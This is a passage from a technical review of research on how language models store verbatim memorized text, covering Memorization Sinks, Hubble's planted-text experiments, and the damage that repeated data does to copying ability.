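Ghosal and colleagues next tested whether a different kind of training could keep memorized text separate. They first divided the neurons of every MLP block into memorization neurons, which were updated only on the repeated stories, and general neurons, which were updated only on all other stories. Even with every neuron switched on, the resulting model had a higher validation loss than an ordinary one, because the general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Switching off the memorization neurons raised the loss further, and this increase grew as training continued. All the neurons had been active on every input, so the general neurons had learned to work with whatever the memorization neurons added.

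This complicates the deletion test for shared storage, which removes a direction and checks whether the loss on unrelated text rises. Here it did rise, even though the unrelated text had never updated the deleted neurons. The neurons count as shared because they affected the loss on many texts, but they had learned nothing from those texts. A rise in loss after a deletion therefore does not prove that a memory was built from general mechanisms. The same caution applies to pruning the ordinary model.

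In the researchers' second method, which gives the paper its name, 70% of the neurons in each MLP block are active on all text. The remaining 30% form a pool, and each training sequence activates 30% of that pool according to its ID. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the pool has about 1,200 neurons, and each sequence uses about 370 of them. Every copy of a story has the same ID and so uses the same set. Two different stories have about 110 pool neurons in common, so each story has its own combination of neurons but shares the individual neurons with other stories. After training, the researchers switch off the entire pool.

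| Training method | Loss on new stories | Loss on the repeated stories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, repeated stories included | Lower than with filtering | Close to zero |
| Ordinary, repeated stories filtered out | Highest of the three | Normal for unseen text |
| Reserved pool, switched off afterwards | About the same as ordinary training with repeats | About 66% of a non-memorizing model's |

Filtering out the repeated stories made the model worse on new ones, so it had learned something general from them as well as their wording. Some of the gain on new stories may come from longer training, because the repeated stories supplied 39% of the sequences. The reserved pool kept the gain and removed much of the memorization, but the loss on the repeated stories stayed about a third below that of a model that had never memorized them. The model's loss on them began to rise late in training, so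 the shared neurons seem to have gradually lost what they had stored of the stories.

Ghosal and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on one and two billion tokens. Most of the data was web text, and the repeated part was 5,000 TinyStories documents. After ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on held-out ones. Switching off the reserved neurons closed at least half of this gap. Loss on new stories was similar to or lower than that of a model that had seen each story only once.

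In another small run, one story appeared every 40 training steps. Under ordinary training, the loss on it fell with each encounter and rose again in between, even late in training. The swings were smaller with reserved neurons, which other sequences updated less often. These swings directly show the kind of interference that the Pythia studies inferred from gradients. The method relied on consistent IDs. It tolerated errors in 10% of the encounters but isolated the stories much less well when half the IDs were wrong.

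Under ordinary training, a story with 128 copies shares storage with general abilities, apparently because nearly every neuron responds to many texts and few places are safe from interference. But if training provides a protected place, much of the memory collects there. This agrees with the one-weight model, in which repetition makes shared storage possible but not necessary.

### General machinery for reciting text

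Before these experiments, Huang and colleagues tested the idea that recitation depends on general abilities. In 2024, they trained pairs of Pythia models from the same checkpoint. One model in each pair continued training on the original data, while the other also trained on new texts that the researchers inserted at regular intervals. These texts were 256 tokens long and came from web pages published after the original data. Each text also had a shuffled version, with the same tokens in random order.

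The models did not memorize a text after a single encounter. With 128 sequences in each training step, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced at most about 12 tokens of a natural text and five of a shuffled one, and it reproduced less with larger batches. After 20 to 40 encounters, models that started from later checkpoints memorized longer passages than those that started from earlier ones. Models from all but one of the checkpoints also memorized natural texts better than shuffled ones.

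General ability evidently helps a model memorize, but this alone does not show where the model stores the text. A better model can predict more of the passage from grammar and context, so it has less to store. It could still store the rest in a direction used only for that passage.

In a second test, Huang and colleagues gave the same opening to a 160-million-parameter model that had memorized the planted texts and to its partner that had never seen them. They copied internal states from the first model into the second and checked whether the second now produced the memorized token. For each MLP or attention component, they compared copying its output with copying only its input and letting the second model's own weights process it.

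If copying a component's input works as well as copying its output, the component's weights did not need to change for the model to recite the text. In most layers, copying the input had more than half the effect of copying the output. It had only about 30% of the effect for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention in layers 1 and 4. The weights there must have changed more, which fits Hedderich and colleagues' finding that lower layers are important for memorized text. In a related experiment, a model could still memorize text with its attention patterns frozen as they were after general training.

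This is evidence that the two models share machinery for processing memories, not that they store the same text. The second model had never seen the planted texts, so its weights could only process a memory transplanted into it. The text may be stored in a few weight directions in the lower layers, with general mechanisms in higher layers turning it into words. The transplants could produce one or two memorized tokens but almost never four. The planted texts also all appeared at the same rate, once in every 10,000 examples, so the test cannot show whether more copies lead to more sharing.

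Huang and colleagues concluded that verbatim memorization would be very difficult to isolate without degrading the model. The reserved neurons in *Memorization Sinks* support this conclusion for models already trained in the ordinary way, but they also show that memorization of natural text is not inherently difficult to isolate.

### A small repeated fraction and the loss of copying

An earlier experiment found that repeated text can damage a general ability even when most of the data is new. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models at Anthropic on 100 billion tokens. In the main runs, 90% of the tokens were unique and 10% came from a small pool repeated many times. Repetition raised test loss most at an intermediate number of repeats. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was a pool of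 0.1% of the data repeated 100 times. The resulting model performed about as well as one half its size or slightly smaller (the paper gives both 400 and 340 million parameters). Chudnovsky and colleagues later found a similar peak.

Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by putting the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* in the prompt 11 times in a row. A model that can copy should predict each repetition easily, whatever the text is about. When repeated data made up 3% of training, at the number of repeats that did the most harm, models performed on this test like ones up to three times smaller. On ordinary test loss, the same models performed like ones at most 1.15 times smaller.

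The damage is easy to see in models with a single attention layer, tested on a paragraph that contains the name "Potters" several times. At the last three occurrences, a model trained on unique text gave "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot", while a model trained with 10% repeated data gave it less than 4%. Larger models copy with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Repeated data weakened the heads' ability to find the earlier occurrence, in some cases far more than it affected overall performance.

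Hernandez and colleagues explain why training might lead to such a bad result with a rough calculation. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and a model half that size about 2.2. Suppose the larger model memorizes the repeated 10% perfectly, at the cost of performing like the smaller one on everything else. Its average training loss is then

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

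This is slightly below 2.0, so the trade lowers the training loss even though it makes the model worse on new text. The damage is greatest at intermediate repeat counts, because the model cannot memorize the pool when there are very few repeats, and when there are very many, the pool is so small that memorizing it takes little capacity.

In this account, the repeated texts compete with copying for capacity and take over weights that would otherwise have served it. In shared storage, by contrast, one set of weights serves both. The weights taken over may then affect little besides the repeated texts, which would make them closer to the texts' own directions. Hernandez and colleagues describe something like this in a two-layer model, where a head for simpler patterns seems to have replaced the induction head entirely. They did not count how many weights the memorized texts occupied, so the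 capacity explanation remains a plausible hypothesis.

However, when they trained a model further on Python code, it soon forgot the repeated texts. Unrelated data must therefore have been able to change the weights that held those texts, which it could not have done if each text had been stored purely in its own directions. Competition during pretraining is compatible with weights that are still partly shared when pretraining ends.

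The harm in these experiments is consistent with the benefit of repeated stories in *Memorization Sinks*, because repeated text can be better than no such text and still worse than fresh text. Hernandez and colleagues replaced new text with repeated text from the same source, while in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment the alternative to repetition was training on fewer stories.

The harm also occurred without any one text making up a large share of the training data. Each repeated sequence was 8,192 tokens long and appeared 100 times, so its copies made up about one in 120,000 training tokens. Together, the repeated sequences made up 10%. The mislabelled photographs similarly affected the top of the curvature spectrum as a group.

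### Hubble and the size of the corpus

In *Hubble*, the largest of the planted experiments, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 and 500 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and token count, they trained a standard model and a "perturbed" one with planted texts, eight models in all. The planted texts include passages from books, biographies, chat logs and questions from standard tests. The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for the smaller sets of texts, and removed matching documents from the rest of the corpus.

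The copies total about 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. Wei and colleagues found no loss of general ability, so at this scale the planted texts don't seem to compete noticeably for capacity. Per token, 256 copies in the smaller corpus correspond to about 10,000 copies in the four trillion tokens of OLMo 2 7B. If such a text is a hundred times sharper along its own direction, the simple crossover formula puts that direction level with shared directions that about one sequence in a thousand uses.

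The table shows how well the loss of the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens distinguishes planted texts from similar texts that were not in its training data. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen planted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen text from the other group, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Copies | Passages from little-known books | Biographies | Test questions |
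|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A single copy barely raises the score, and beyond 64 copies the score cannot rise further. Other measures change only at higher copy counts. In the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss, but exact recitation did not increase until 16 copies. The 8B models memorized texts at lower copy counts than the 1B models.

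The main finding is that the same number of copies leads to weaker memorization in the larger corpus on nearly every test. Wei and colleagues call this "dilution". They use the term for how well the model learns a text, whereas in the curvature argument it refers to how little one text contributes to an average over many. Both kinds of dilution depend on the text's share of the corpus, not only on the number of copies.

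Hubble's models memorized a text less well when the same number of copies appeared in a corpus five times as large. The one-weight model without weight decay doesn't explain this, because its outcome depends only on nt/N. A single pass over five times as much data multiplies both the number of sequences N and the training time t by five, so at the same learning rate the text should be memorized equally well in either corpus. Something must therefore weaken the memory between encounters. Weight decay could do this, and so could the other texts. Either way, the result counts against the simplest version of an own direction, in which nothing opposes the memory.

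Memorization also depends on when the texts appear in training, not only on their share of the corpus. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens and planted the texts during only part of each run. When all the texts came in the first quarter, the final model showed no sign of having memorized them. When they came in the last quarter, at the same share of the corpus, the final model memorized more than when the copies were spread over the whole run.

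These models would make a good test of the dilution argument. A Fisher matrix computed over the whole corpus gives a planted text the same weight, n/N, whether it appeared early or late in training, so any difference in curvature along that text's gradient would have to come from what the model had learned and retained. Comparing texts with 1 to 256 copies within one model would also include the effect of n/N, which rises with the number of copies. Because the researchers assigned the copy counts at random, differences between kinds of text would not distort this comparison the way they distort comparisons involving licences and famous quotations.

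Hubble also includes an attempt to delete memorized text. Wei and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to half of the book passages and biographies with 256 copies, hoping to leave the other half intact. None of the methods succeeded, and each also damaged the texts it should have kept and worsened performance on similar texts that the model had never seen.

If every passage had its own direction, a precise enough method could delete one without affecting the others. The failure to do so is compatible with shared storage, or with components that the model uses to recite many memorized texts, like the attention head in the 1B Pythia model. It may also reflect imprecise methods, since none of them looked for directions specific to individual texts. Comparing texts that have 256 copies with texts that have only 16 would be more informative. If repetition moves text into shared directions,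 deleting the texts with 256 copies should cause more collateral damage for the same amount of forgetting.

### Where the memorization curve levels off

Hubble's scores rise with the logarithm of the number of copies and then flatten. Studies of natural duplicates find a similar curve. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, tested GPT-Neo models of about 0.1 to 6 billion parameters on 1,000 sequences from The Pile with up to 1,000 exact copies each. Larger models recited more sequences exactly. The rate of exact recitation also rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies, then levelled off among sequences with 100 to 1,000 copies.

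Arnold was mainly interested in how a text's complexity affects this curve. The measure of complexity was intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways a text's token representations vary. It was about 2 for a passage from a website's privacy policy and about 9 for a description of a lakeside town. Models recited simple texts more often than complex ones when there were fewer than ten copies, but complexity hardly mattered when there were more than a hundred. However, Arnold counted only exact copies, and formulaic texts such as privacy policies tend to have many near-duplicates, so uncounted copies may explain some of the apparent effect of simplicity.

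In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) scored how much of the true continuation Pythia models reproduced for about 10,000 sequences, and counted those with scores above 0.5 as memorized. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the average score of the memorized group rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 as the number of repeats went from 0 to 60. This shows that once a model recites a text, more copies can improve the recitation only slightly. The increase is small partly because the group contains only sequences with high scores, and the averages don't give the probability that a text with 60 copies is memorized.

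Curvature can keep changing after the recitation curve goes flat. The next table shows results from the one-weight model with weight decay for Hubble's copy counts, in one corpus and in another five times as large. The strength of the weight decay, γ, is arbitrarily set to the share of one copy in the smaller corpus, so only the shape of the curves matters. The table gives the probability p of the correct token (guessing between the two possible tokens gives 0.5) and the text's aggregate curvature as a multiple of γ.

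| Copies | p, smaller corpus | Curvature, smaller corpus | p, larger corpus | Curvature, larger corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 1.7 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.86 | 1.6 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 4.0 | 0.94 | 2.7 |

In the smaller corpus, p at first rises by about 0.14 with each fourfold increase in copies, then levels off near 1. In the larger corpus, p is lower at every copy count. The toy model therefore reproduces both the shape of the memorization curve and the dilution seen in Hubble, although nobody fitted it to either.

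Between 16 and 256 copies, p rises by only about 0.1, while curvature more than doubles. The increase in curvature is still small for sixteen times as many copies.

However, saturation is not specific evidence for this slow growth. Recitation would also level off under gradient flow without weight decay, where the curvature of well-learned texts would not depend on the number of copies. A recitation test cannot separate the two cases because recitation barely changes once p is high. The steady increase at low copy counts is more informative. It is evidence against the extreme case of sign descent, in which a model would learn rare and common texts equally fast.

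*Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) describes a way to vary a model's confidence while keeping share fixed, which would help show how much of a change in curvature comes from each. The method adds a second term to the training loss, a cross-entropy computed after dividing the model's scores by a temperature of 0.1. This term pushes the model to be more confident about its training text, and researchers can adjust its weight without changing how often the model sees each sequence.

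In the experiments, ordinary training left the loss on rare sequences about 4.4 points higher than on frequent ones. With most of the weight on the added term, both losses fell and the gap shrank to 2.5. Models trained this way on Hubble's planted texts would differ in p at every copy count while n/N stayed the same. Computing their Fisher matrices with the ordinary loss would show how much confidence alone flattens the direction of a memorized text.
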